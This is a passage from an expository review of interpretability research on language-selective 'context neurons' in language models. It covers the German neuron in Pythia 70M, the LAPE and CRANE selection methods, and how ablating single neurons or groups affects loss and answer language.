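The larger model may have finer features. A single French neuron might split into separate neurons for parliamentary French, informal French and French poetry, each of which matters only for part of the text. A neuron for capital letters may likewise split into several narrower ones. Such fine distinctions occur even in small models. Gibson found a neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

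The probing results only partly support this explanation. If features split, a probe should need more neurons to identify the original feature in a larger model. For programming languages, Gurnee and colleagues found that the representation became sparser as the models grew, so a few neurons were enough to identify the language. Splitting therefore doesn't seem to be the main trend for programming languages, at least in this family of models.

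The larger model may instead have several neurons that detect French, any one of which is enough, so ablating one has little effect on the loss. A search with single-neuron probes can easily miss these duplicates because it keeps only the best neuron. Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeating the search after removing the neurons it has already found.

The third possibility is that the neuron accounts for a smaller share of the model's ability to predict French text. A model with 32 layers has many more components that can raise the probability of French words, and it may predict the next word well enough from the preceding phrase without much help from a general signal for French. This explanation doesn't require any other neuron to duplicate the French neuron.

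These explanations predict different results for two experiments, one that examines the damage token by token and one that ablates several related neurons together:

| Explanation | Damage from ablating one neuron | Damage from ablating several related neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Finer features | Large on a few kinds of French text and close to zero on the rest | About the sum of the separate effects, each on different text |
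| Duplicates | Close to zero everywhere | Much more than the sum of the separate effects |
| Smaller share of the work | Small but widespread | About the sum of the separate effects, on the same text |

The second experiment should measure logits as well as loss, because contributions that add up exactly in the logits can still appear to reinforce one another in the loss. Measuring only the loss could therefore make the third explanation look like the second.

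Gurnee and colleagues propose testing for feature splitting more directly by training a probe to predict the activation of a broad neuron from the sum of a few narrower ones. If a handful of neurons in Pythia 6.9B together reproduced the activations of the French neuron in Pythia 70M, that would be good evidence of splitting. A simpler first step would be to ablate the best French neuron in each of the seven models, using the same text and replacement value. This would at least show whether the effect on loss falls steadily with model size.

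### Neurons for facts about people

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to facts about people. They took names from Wikidata, a public database, and searched the Pile for passages that mention those people. Each example ended with the person's name. The probes used only the activations on the surname, because a first name often reveals a person's gender. No name appeared more than three times in a dataset, which limited how much a probe could rely on a few famous people.

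In Pythia 6.9B, this search found individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or whether the person was alive. The researchers also looked for neurons for six occupations: actor, athlete, journalist, politician, researcher and singer. They then had the model classify people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive, using prompts with a few solved examples.

Ablating individual neurons had very little effect on the model's answers. The researchers report this negative result without figures and offer two explanations. Earlier parts of the model may already have computed the fact, so the neuron only responds to it. Alternatively, other components may supply the same information, so the model can do without any one neuron.

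The result is hard to compare with the one for French because the tests differ, and classification is a coarser measure than loss. For example, if the correct answer's logit is 2 higher than that of the only alternative and ablation reduces the lead to 1.7, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.17 nats but the model still answers correctly. The models also differ in size. The neurons presented come from Pythia 6.9B, where ablating even a context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, an effect that would rarely change an answer.

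*Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* (2024) reports a clearer result from ablating a larger set of neurons. The experiment tested whether GPT-2 XL associates the sounds of names with gender, as people do. Ablating the five neurons most relevant to the task lowered the model's score from 0.51 to 0.34, and ablating the top 50 lowered it to 0.03. Ablating five random neurons gave a score of 0.52. So a few of the model's 307,200 neurons can matter for a task involving gender. But guessing a gender from the sound of a name is different from recalling it for a known person, and the experiment doesn't show how much any one of the five neurons contributed.

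### The German neuron in Pythia 70M

The most detailed study of a single context neuron, by Quirke and colleagues including Gurnee and Nanda, examined a neuron for German in Pythia 70M. The neuron is called L3N669 because it is neuron 669 in layer 3. Layer numbers start from 0, so this is the fourth of the model's six layers.

The researchers found the neuron by probing activations on single tokens instead of averages over passages. For every neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German and 10,000 on English text from EuroParl. They used 16,000 of these to find the best threshold for telling the languages apart and tested it on the other 4,000.

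L3N669 had the highest F1 score of any neuron, 0.97. A classifier that labelled every token as German would score 0.67 on this test. If the errors were split equally between the two languages, the neuron would misclassify about 3% of the tokens in each. A score this high on individual tokens is much stronger evidence than a similar score on whole passages.

The score does not show that the neuron responds only to German. English was the only other language in the test, so a neuron that also activated on Dutch or Swedish could have scored just as well. The test was also limited to text from one parliament.

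To ablate the neuron, Quirke and colleagues fixed its activation at its average on English text. In the fully trained model, this raised the loss on German text by over 10%. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar increase of 8% for French in a model of the same size, although they used a different replacement value.

The replacement value can matter a great deal. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on sets of language neurons. In one case, the average activation of the English neurons on English text was within about half a standard deviation of zero, so setting their activations to zero did no detectable damage. Replacing them with the average for other languages, about 1.5 standard deviations away, raised the loss on English.

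This problem is less likely for the neurons in Pythia 70M. The output of GELU is never below about −0.17, so a neuron that is mostly inactive on English text will have an average activation close to zero on that text. Zero ablation and replacement with the English average should give similar results, as long as the neuron's activations on German text are much higher.

### What the German neuron does

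Quirke and colleagues used caching and patching to separate the neuron's direct and indirect effects. Both contributed substantially to the rise in loss on German text.

The neuron's direct effect is to make common German words more likely. The researchers took the 200 most frequent tokens in each language and removed those without letters and those common in both languages, which left 188 per language. They calculated the neuron's direct contribution to each token's logit. The neuron strongly raised the logits of the German tokens, while its average effect on the English ones was close to zero.

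This calculation uses only the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on a choice of test passages. It also supports interpreting L3N669 as a German neuron, since a neuron for text in any language other than English would be less likely to favour German words in particular. But the researchers compared only German and English tokens, so the neuron might also raise the logits of tokens from related languages.

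The indirect effect depends on neurons in later layers that detect the beginning of a common German sequence and raise the probability of the token that completes it, but only if the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call these sequences contextual n-grams and studied those three tokens long, or trigrams.

A simplified later neuron shows how this could work. Let $n$ be 1 if the preceding tokens match the beginning of the trigram and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be 1 if the German neuron is active and 0 otherwise. The later neuron's activation could then be

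$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(n + g - 1)$$

$g$ is 1 when the German neuron is active and the preceding tokens match, and 0 otherwise. If the same tokens appear in English text, $g$ is 0 and the later neuron stays inactive. Ablating the German neuron makes $g$ 0 on German text too, so the later neuron stops completing the trigram even when the preceding tokens match.

A combination of later neurons seems to detect each contextual n-gram, since Quirke and colleagues note that the n-grams do not correspond to individual neurons. The apparently monosemantic German neuron is therefore part of a computation that also relies on a distributed representation.

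### How the researchers chose the trigrams

Quirke and colleagues searched for places in German text where ablating the neuron raised the loss sharply through its indirect effect. They kept only trigrams that met three further conditions:

- The total rise in loss was high.
- The intact model predicted the trigram well.
- The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect.

Each trigram then had to pass a test outside its original sentence, in which the researchers placed it after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German ones. These tokens indicate that the text is German but form no meaningful sentence, so the prediction could not depend on the wider meaning of the original passage. The researchers used 189 trigrams for their final measurements.

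On these trigrams, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the trigrams for their dependence on the neuron, so the figure can't be generalised to other German text. Choosing trigrams that the intact model predicts well also makes the percentage increase larger, because a rise of 0.5 nats is 100% of a starting loss of 0.5 but only 17% of a starting loss of 3.

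The selection also means that the dominance of the indirect effect on these trigrams is not a separate finding. The experiment shows that the German neuron helps to complete some trigrams through later layers, but not how common such trigrams are or how much of the 10% rise in loss on ordinary German text they account for. Quirke and colleagues say the neuron may also contribute to other circuits.

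### How the model comes to depend on the neuron

Pythia's published checkpoints allowed Quirke and colleagues to follow the neuron through training:

| Checkpoint | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| About 10 | The model quickly learns to predict English, German and the chosen trigrams. Many neurons begin to distinguish German from English. |
| 10 to 15 | Most of these neurons stop doing so. |
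| 13 | The F1 score of L3N669 reaches 0.9. |
| 20 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by 0.4%. |
| 30 | The F1 score reaches 0.97. Until about this point, ablation has a negligible effect on the trigrams. |
| 100 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by over 10%. |

The neuron could identify German with nearly its full accuracy by checkpoint 20, but the effect of ablating it grew at least 25-fold between checkpoints 20 and 100. Even for a single neuron, then, a high F1 score is a poor measure of how much the model's predictions depend on it.

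The model also gained little visible benefit from depending on the German neuron. It learned to predict the trigrams around checkpoint 10, when ablating the neuron made hardly any difference, and its predictions improved only slightly afterwards. Later in training, ablating the neuron made these predictions worse. This supports Leavitt and Morcos's warning that ablation can't show whether a network needed a neuron in the first place.

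Quirke and colleagues do not know why the dependence develops. They suggest that it reduces interference, because a layer that detects many n-grams in superposition may respond weakly to the wrong ones. Requiring the German neuron to be active would keep the layer's responses for German n-grams from adding noise to predictions on English text. They did not test this explanation, though it fits the theory of superposition.

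The gradual change complicates the quantization model, a hypothesis that a network's abilities consist of separate pieces, each learned suddenly. The German neuron and the ability to predict the trigrams both appeared quickly, but the connection between them developed slowly. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, one that forms from parts that already exist. They do not claim to have refuted the quantization model, partly because the sudden change around checkpoint 10 may be a side effect of the training schedule, which raises the learning rate at the start.

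Quirke and colleagues also changed their account of the timing slightly. In an earlier abstract, they described the circuit of the German neuron itself as forming gradually. In the full paper, they report that the neuron developed mostly during the rapid change around checkpoint 10, then improved more slowly up to checkpoint 30.

### The other 228 neurons

The researchers found 229 neurons, about 1.9% of those in the model, whose F1 score for telling German from English reached at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most held this role only briefly, and ablating most of them one at a time had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. L3N669 is one of the few that kept the role and gradually became important. Other researchers have found a similar pattern in image models, where neurons selective for one class form early in training and later disappear.

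This is strong evidence that a context neuron can be accurate without being useful to the model. Searching by F1 score alone at checkpoint 10 would have returned many neurons that individually have almost no effect on the loss.

This result is weaker evidence that the model made no use of these neurons. Around checkpoint 10, many of them carried much the same information, so they may have been duplicates whose importance would appear only if the researchers ablated them together.

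Another limitation is that the researchers measured the loss at every tenth checkpoint, but most of the neurons lost their accuracy between checkpoints 10 and 15. Only the measurement at checkpoint 10 came close to the time when the neurons distinguished German best, and the model was changing quickly at that point.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compares neurons that recur in separately trained copies of GPT-2 with neurons that do not. At every training checkpoint, ablating all the recurring neurons raised the loss more than ablating the others. The study chose neurons for their consistency between models, not for responding to a particular context, so it doesn't show whether other context neurons become important as slowly as L3N669 did.

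### Evidence from newer and larger models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of these experiments, ablating one context neuron at a time, on a newer or larger model. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to apply to leading models such as GPT-4, but warned that their largest model was too small to rule out important differences. This is a particular concern for the ablation results, because the effect was already small at 6.9 billion parameters.

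*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) measured the total and direct effects of single neurons in several models, including the larger models Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons adjust how confident a prediction is or how closely it follows the overall frequency of tokens. They affect predictions in every context, so the results don't show the effect of switching off a French or German neuron. The samples for Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B were also small, with 30 sequences of 256 tokens per model.

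Ablating a typical neuron may have an effect too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated MLP neurons in a model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before answering. Ablating one neuron changed the loss on the reasoning text by a median of 0.000024 nats. Changes no larger than rounding errors had an effect of about 0.0001 nats, roughly four times as much.

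Mishra also ranked the neurons by their effect on each half of the data. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, so they were almost entirely noise. For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.78, so those measurements were fairly reproducible.

The effect of ablating a group of neurons also differed from the sum of its members' separate effects. Ablating all 100 neurons together raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the sum was negative in every group. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel out. A systematic rounding error could also explain the difference, because most of the values in each sum were smaller than the method could reliably measure.

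Mishra did not choose neurons for their selectivity, so these results provide a baseline that a context neuron's effect would have to exceed. A neuron that raised a loss of 2 nats by 0.2% would add 0.004 nats, about 40 times the rounding noise. The method should therefore be able to detect context neurons in this model, on text from their own context, if they are as important as the one in Pythia 6.9B.

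Larger models can also be extremely sensitive to changes in a few units. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to a short text, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and set the top units to zero one at a time until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to more than $10^{21}$. The loss rose from 2.3 to about 50 nats, far worse than random guessing.

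The damage can appear suddenly as more units are switched off. Qin and colleagues asked a model with 70 billion parameters "What is the capital of France?" The model still gave "Paris" a probability of 74% after they set the first critical unit to zero, but this fell to 46% with two units at zero and 0.0005% with three. Measuring units like these one at a time could make them look much less important than they are together.

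These results show that a small ablation can be harmful in a large model, but the units are quite different from context neurons. They seem to support the model's general ability to produce language, and ablating them ruins predictions on all kinds of text. Qin and colleagues also define a neuron much more broadly. They count over 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-parameter model, about 2,100 times the number of MLP neurons in Pythia 6.9B. Most of the critical units were in the part of the MLP that writes its output to the residual stream, where a single coordinate can combine contributions from every neuron in the layer.

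## Ablating groups of language-selective neurons in larger models

Researchers who study larger multilingual models usually ablate hundreds or thousands of neurons together, partly because testing neurons one at a time takes so much compute. LLaMA-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, has about 2.29 million neurons. Testing each one on a million tokens in each of seven languages would mean running the model on about 16 trillion tokens, more than the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B.

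The other reason is that ablating one neuron in a large model can have an effect too small to measure, or no effect because other neurons serve the same function. Ablating a set of neurons usually has a larger and more repeatable effect. It also removes these redundant neurons together, if the search has found them all.

### Language activation probability entropy

Most of this research selects neurons with a method that Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced under the name language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It has five steps:

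1. Run the model on text in several languages. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages: English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese.
2. For each neuron and each language $k$, calculate $p_k$, the fraction of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
3. Divide each fraction by the sum over all the languages, so that the results add up to 1.
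4. Calculate the entropy of these shares. It is low when one or two languages account for most of the total.
5. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that are rarely active in every language. Assign each neuron to every language in which $p_k$ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.515 for LLaMA-2 70B.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

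Four imaginary neurons and four languages show how the score behaves:

| Neuron | French | Spanish | German | English | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| D | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.82 |

Neuron A's fractions add up to 0.80, so its shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which gives an entropy of 0.82. Neuron D has the same shares and entropy, but it is active on fewer than 1% of French tokens, so the threshold excludes it. Neuron C has the highest possible entropy for four languages.

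Neuron B has the lowest score, even though it responds equally to French and Spanish. A low score therefore does not mean that a neuron is monosemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) likewise notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them.

Languages often share these neurons. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, but their counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron. The average for the 7-billion-parameter version is slightly lower, at about 1.4, so their counts do not support their claim that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language.

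LAPE selected only 836 neurons for English, but about 5,000 or more for every other language. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer neurons for English because English makes up almost 90% of its training data. Alternatively, the neurons that matter most for English may also be active in other languages, which would make their entropy too high for LAPE to select them.

LAPE also overlooks neurons that identify a language by being inactive. A neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in Spanish, German and English but never in French has an activation rate that distinguishes French from the other three, yet its score is 1.10, well above neuron A's. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes a method that also finds these neurons by comparing the whole distribution of activations. Intervening on the neurons that both methods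 found had the most language-specific effects, followed by those that only the newer method found and then those that only LAPE found.

Another limitation of LAPE is that it ignores part of how newer models calculate a neuron's output. Models in the LLaMA family multiply each neuron's activation by a second number, calculated from the same input, before writing the result to the residual stream. This number can be negative, so the neuron can push the stream in either of two opposite directions. LAPE considers only whether the activation is above zero. Setting the activation to zero still removes the neuron's whole output.

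### How to read a grid of ablation effects

Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero in turn and measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. Their grid of results has a row for each ablated set and a column for each test language. The diagonal shows how ablating each set affects its own language, and the other cells show the effects on other languages.

In LLaMA-2 7B, the large increases in perplexity were mostly in the language whose neurons were ablated, and ablating random neurons produced no such pattern. A version of the method that selected neurons by their mean activation, instead of the fraction of tokens on which they were active, did worse. For example, ablating the neurons it selected for Indonesian also affected Spanish.

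Raw changes in perplexity are not comparable between columns, because the languages start from different perplexities. If perplexity rises from 8 to 10 on French and from 20 to 25 on Chinese, the increase is 2 for French and 5 for Chinese, but the loss rises by 0.22 nats in both cases. Converting each cell to a change in loss avoids this problem.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate LLaMA-2 70B's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Subtracting each score from the intact model's score gives a grid of the same kind:

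| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
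| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |

In the grid, every language's score falls most when its own neurons are removed, but removing some groups of neurons hurts another language more than their own. Removing the Spanish neurons lowers the French score more than the Spanish one, and removing the Japanese neurons lowers the Chinese score more than the Japanese one. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowers the Spanish and French scores slightly more than the Vietnamese one.

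Some of this comes from the different starting scores. As a percentage of the original score, the Spanish and Japanese sets do the most damage to their own languages, and only the Vietnamese set remains an exception. The Chinese and Japanese sets also have about a quarter of their neurons in common, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters. They found a similar link between French and Spanish. When they ablated larger French sets, up to 10% of all neurons, perplexity rose sharply on French and noticeably on Spanish, but much less on the other languages.

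### Culture and programming languages

Namazifard and Galke (2025) applied the same method to cultures in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looking for neurons that respond to a culture and not just to its language. They assembled 69 datasets of proverbs, survey answers, social norms, literature and similar material from six cultures: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They calculated entropy over cultures instead of languages and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

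To separate culture from language, they also ran LAPE on Wikipedia and excluded from the culture neurons any that it selected for the matching language. On average, 56.7% remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing only these neurons raised perplexity about 76.3% as much as ablating all the culture neurons. Ablating the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect.

Namazifard and Galke conclude that the model stores much of its cultural knowledge separately from language. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because damage might not grow in proportion to the number of neurons ablated. If it grew with the square root of the number, any 57% of the culture neurons would produce about 75% of the effect. Ablating a random 57% of them would provide the missing comparison.

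The division between culture and language also depends on the 1% cutoff. A neuron that just missed the cutoff for Persian on Wikipedia could still count as a pure culture neuron. It might respond to Persian proverbs because they are in informal Persian, which is rare on Wikipedia. Testing the neurons on English text about Iranian culture would help separate responses to the culture from responses to the language.

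Namazifard and Galke found no neurons common to all six cultures and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But they could hardly have found any with their method, because it selects neurons with low entropy, and a neuron equally active in every culture has the highest possible entropy.

Programming languages are harder to separate. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English, using up to 50,000 files or articles for each. LAPE normally selects different numbers of neurons for different languages, so they selected the same number for each, starting with 400. They call a language's set of neurons effective if ablating it raises perplexity more on that language than on the others.

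In Llama 3.1 8B, most languages had an effective set, and the gap between the target and the other languages usually widened as the sets grew. C# and Java had no clearly effective set, and the gap was also small for C++ and HTML. C# and Java were among the languages whose code the model represented most similarly to equivalent code in other languages. The researchers suggest that the neurons LAPE selected for these two are more widely shared with other languages. Many programming languages also have keywords such as "if", "for" and "return" in common.

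The same search largely failed in CodeLlama 7B, a model that Meta trained mainly on code. English was the only language with a set of neurons whose ablation clearly harmed performance in that language more than in the others. When the researchers ablated more than 12,500 neurons, performance sometimes fell more in other languages than in the target language. They suspect that the heavy training on code led the programming languages to share neurons, but they did not test this on other models. They also warn that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds.

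Individual neurons for C# or Java could still exist despite these failures. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for Go in Pythia 1B by searching for the best single neuron, but a set of 400 may contain many that respond to several related languages. Whether a neuron looks specific to one language also depends on which other languages the researchers include. A neuron for curly-bracket syntax would look specific to Java if no other language in the test used curly brackets.

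### When zero is too weak

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) extended LAPE to 21 languages and four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Related languages shared many neurons. Swedish and Danish shared 290 in Llama 3.1 8B, about three quarters of each language's set. Languages with their own scripts had larger and more separate sets. Tibetan had 1,492 neurons, compared with 61 for English. Since LAPE can't distinguish a language from its script, some of the Tibetan neurons may respond only to Tibetan characters.

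The researchers tested whether changing these neurons could make a model answer in a different language from the question. They asked six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in all 21 languages. To activate a target language, they took each of its neurons and added the neuron's average activation in that language to its current value. With the largest sets of neurons, this alone made Llama 3.1 8B answer in the target language 43% of the time. Also setting the neurons for the question's language to zero raised this to 55%.

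A second experiment used 70 English questions and no target language. Setting the English neurons to zero did not stop Llama 3.1 8B from answering in English, so the researchers had to set them to −1. The model then sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. When they suppressed the French neurons too, it answered mostly in Russian. Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, required −2.5, and no value between 0 and −2 was sufficient.

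Setting a neuron to these negative values reverses its usual signal, which pushes the model away from English, whereas ablation silences the neuron. The activation function in these models, SiLU, never goes below about −0.28, so a neuron cannot normally produce values of −1 or −2.5. The change in output shows that the neurons can influence the choice of language, but the weaker results at zero are more direct evidence of how much they contribute in normal use.

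Setting the neurons to zero may have a weak effect because the model has many other sources of information about which language to use, including the English words in the question. It may also be because LAPE finds few English neurons. Even at the most generous cutoff, it selected only 151 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1,786 for French. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that selecting neurons individually may overlook larger networks of neurons that represent a language together.

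### Selecting neurons by their effect

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, define a set of neurons as specific to a language if ablating it does more damage to that language than to others. They reject activation as the criterion. Since they cannot test every possible set, they first select candidates by estimating how much each neuron contributes to the output.

Le and Li estimate each neuron's contribution by dividing the model's output score among the neurons, working backwards layer by layer. This gives each neuron a relevance value for each text. They then calculate the kurtosis of these values in each language, which is high when a neuron contributes little to most texts and a great deal to a few. They select neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others, set them to zero and measure how much the model's performance drops.

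They compared their sets with LAPE's and with random sets of the same size in LLaMA-2 7B, using a different multiple-choice test for each language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English, LAPE | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| English, CRANE | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| English, random | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
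| Chinese, LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Chinese, CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Chinese, random | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Vietnamese, LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Vietnamese, random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Ablating the neurons selected by the two methods had very different effects. Ablating LAPE's sets did almost no damage, and did less to each set's own language than ablating random neurons did. Ablating CRANE's English and Vietnamese sets did considerable damage. Le and Li do not report how many neurons the methods' sets share, so the two methods may still have selected many of the same neurons.

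To summarise specificity, Le and Li use a score modelled on F1. If $\Delta$ is the drop in accuracy on the target language, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the largest drop on any other language, and $S$ is the original accuracy on the target, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \Delta_{\text{other}}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta}{S}$$

and the score is their harmonic mean. CRANE's Vietnamese set lowered accuracy by 14.9 points on Vietnamese and 10.6 on English. This gives a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.40 and a score of 0.47.

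CRANE's Chinese set scored 0.078, about half the random set's 0.153, although Le and Li write that CRANE's sets scored higher than random ones in every setting. Ablating the Chinese set lowered accuracy less on Chinese (1.6 points) than on English (2.1) or Vietnamese (3.8), so the set does not meet their definition of Chinese-specific.

The successful sets also look less specific after allowing for guessing. All three tests offer four answers per question, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. Ablating the Vietnamese set reduced Vietnamese accuracy to the level of guessing, but it also removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing in Chinese and half of it in English. By the same measure, ablating the English set reduced performance in Vietnamese and Chinese more than in English.

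It is unclear why ablating LAPE's sets did no harm here when ablating similar sets raised perplexity in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. The difference between the tests may be part of the reason. A multiple-choice test requires the model to understand a question and choose an answer, while perplexity measures how well it predicts every word of a text. Ablating neurons that help produce Vietnamese could therefore raise perplexity but barely change multiple-choice scores.

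That can't be the whole explanation, because LAPE's sets did little harm to open-ended answers either. Ablating its Vietnamese and Chinese sets raised the scores in those languages. Le and Li also define a neuron as any column of an MLP layer's weight matrices, a definition that may include coordinates that combine the output of the whole layer. Ablating such a coordinate could affect every language, which might explain why even their random sets did noticeable damage.

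### What the model loses

Higher perplexity and worse answers could both result from a model losing its knowledge of a language or only its tendency to use it. One of Tang and colleagues' examples suggests the latter. They set the Chinese neurons in LLaMA-2 70B to zero and asked it, in Simplified Chinese, to describe reaching the summit of Mount Everest. The model evidently understood the question, since it wrote about standing on the summit and feeling excited, but it answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English.

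Activating language-selective neurons also changed the language of a model's answers much more than their quality. Without intervention, LLaMA-2 70B answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time. When Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation for that language, the figure rose to 99%, while the rating for the content of the answers rose only from 4.16 to 4.28.

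*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested this distinction directly.

The ICML study ablates a sparse autoencoder feature, rather than a neuron, in Google's Gemma 3. Such a feature is a direction in the model's activations, usually spread over many coordinates, that the autoencoder has learned to detect. Suppressing a single French feature stopped Gemma 3 from producing French but left intact its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

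This result means that loss on French text can rise without the model losing knowledge of French. Suppose a model is given "Le chat dort sur le" and assigns "canapé" (sofa) a probability of 30%, with the rest going to other French words. If an ablation moves half of each French word's probability to English words, "canapé" falls to 15% and the loss on that token rises by 0.69 nats, but the model's ranking of the French words stays the same. A rise of 0.24 nats would require moving only 21% of the probability.

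Researchers could separate the two kinds of damage by splitting the loss. If $F$ is the set of French tokens and $x$ is the correct one, then

$$-\ln p(x) = -\ln P(F) - \ln p(x \mid F)$$

The first term on the right rises when the model gives a lower probability to continuing in French, and the second rises when it is worse at predicting which French word comes next. This split would be approximate because some tokens are shared by several languages.

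A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a model's activations exactly, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) explains that changing the autoencoder's features can't affect the part it fails to reproduce. Some information about French might remain in that part or in other features. Intact comprehension therefore shows that the model can understand French without this one feature, but comprehension could still depend on several others.

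Production and comprehension may also rely on different neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) proposes that some neurons in the earlier layers move text from each language into a shared representation of meaning, and that others in the final layers convert the result back. Tezuka and Inoue scored neurons in Llama 3 8B and two other models by how far each moved the residual stream towards the average position for the shared representation or for the target language.

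In the middle layers, a sentence and its translation normally have more similar representations than two unrelated sentences. Setting the top 1,000 early neurons (about 0.2% of the total) to zero sharply reduced this difference, while ablating 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. These early neurons were not very selective, however. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between their activation and the text's language was 0.03 to 0.16, compared with 0.16 to 0.25 for the late neurons.

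If this pattern is general, a search for selective neurons will mostly find those that help produce a language and miss those that help the model understand it. That would fit the small effect of ablating LAPE's sets on multiple-choice tests and the broader damage from ablating CRANE's. No one has yet tested this by measuring production and comprehension separately after ablating each kind of set.

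### From a group to a single neuron

Ablating a group of neurons measures their combined effect, not how much each one contributes. Tang and colleagues selected 6,082 French neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. The damage to French might come from all of them equally, or from ten of them while the rest do nothing, so the average damage per neuron might not describe any of them.

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that ablating several French autoencoder features together in Gemma 2 2B raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects, with no such excess in other languages. The same could be true of neurons, especially if some are duplicates.

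Repeatedly halving a set would help show whether the damage from ablating it comes from a single neuron or many. If ablating one half does nearly all the damage, researchers can divide that half again, and about 13 rounds would reduce 6,082 neurons to one. If the damage shrinks gradually with each division, the contribution is spread over many neurons. If ablating either half alone does little damage, each half probably compensates when the other is ablated.

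A group's specificity also doesn't show whether its members are monosemantic. Suppose 100 neurons each respond to French and to one other subject, such as chemistry or chess, and that this other subject is different for each neuron. Suppose also that ablating any one neuron raises the loss by 0.01 nats on French and by 0.01 nats on its other subject, and that these effects add up. Ablating all 100 then raises the loss by 1 nat on French but by only 0.01 nats on each of the other subjects. The group looks almost perfectly specific to French, although every neuron in it is polysemantic.

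## Whether selective neurons are the ones that matter

Researchers studying context neurons usually search for selective neurons and ablate only those. This shows what the selective neurons do, but not whether they matter more than the others. To find that out, they would have to ablate neurons across the full range of selectivity and check whether ablating more selective ones does more damage. Most experiments of this kind used image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A unit in these networks is either a single neuron or a feature map, which is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the picture.

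### The original result

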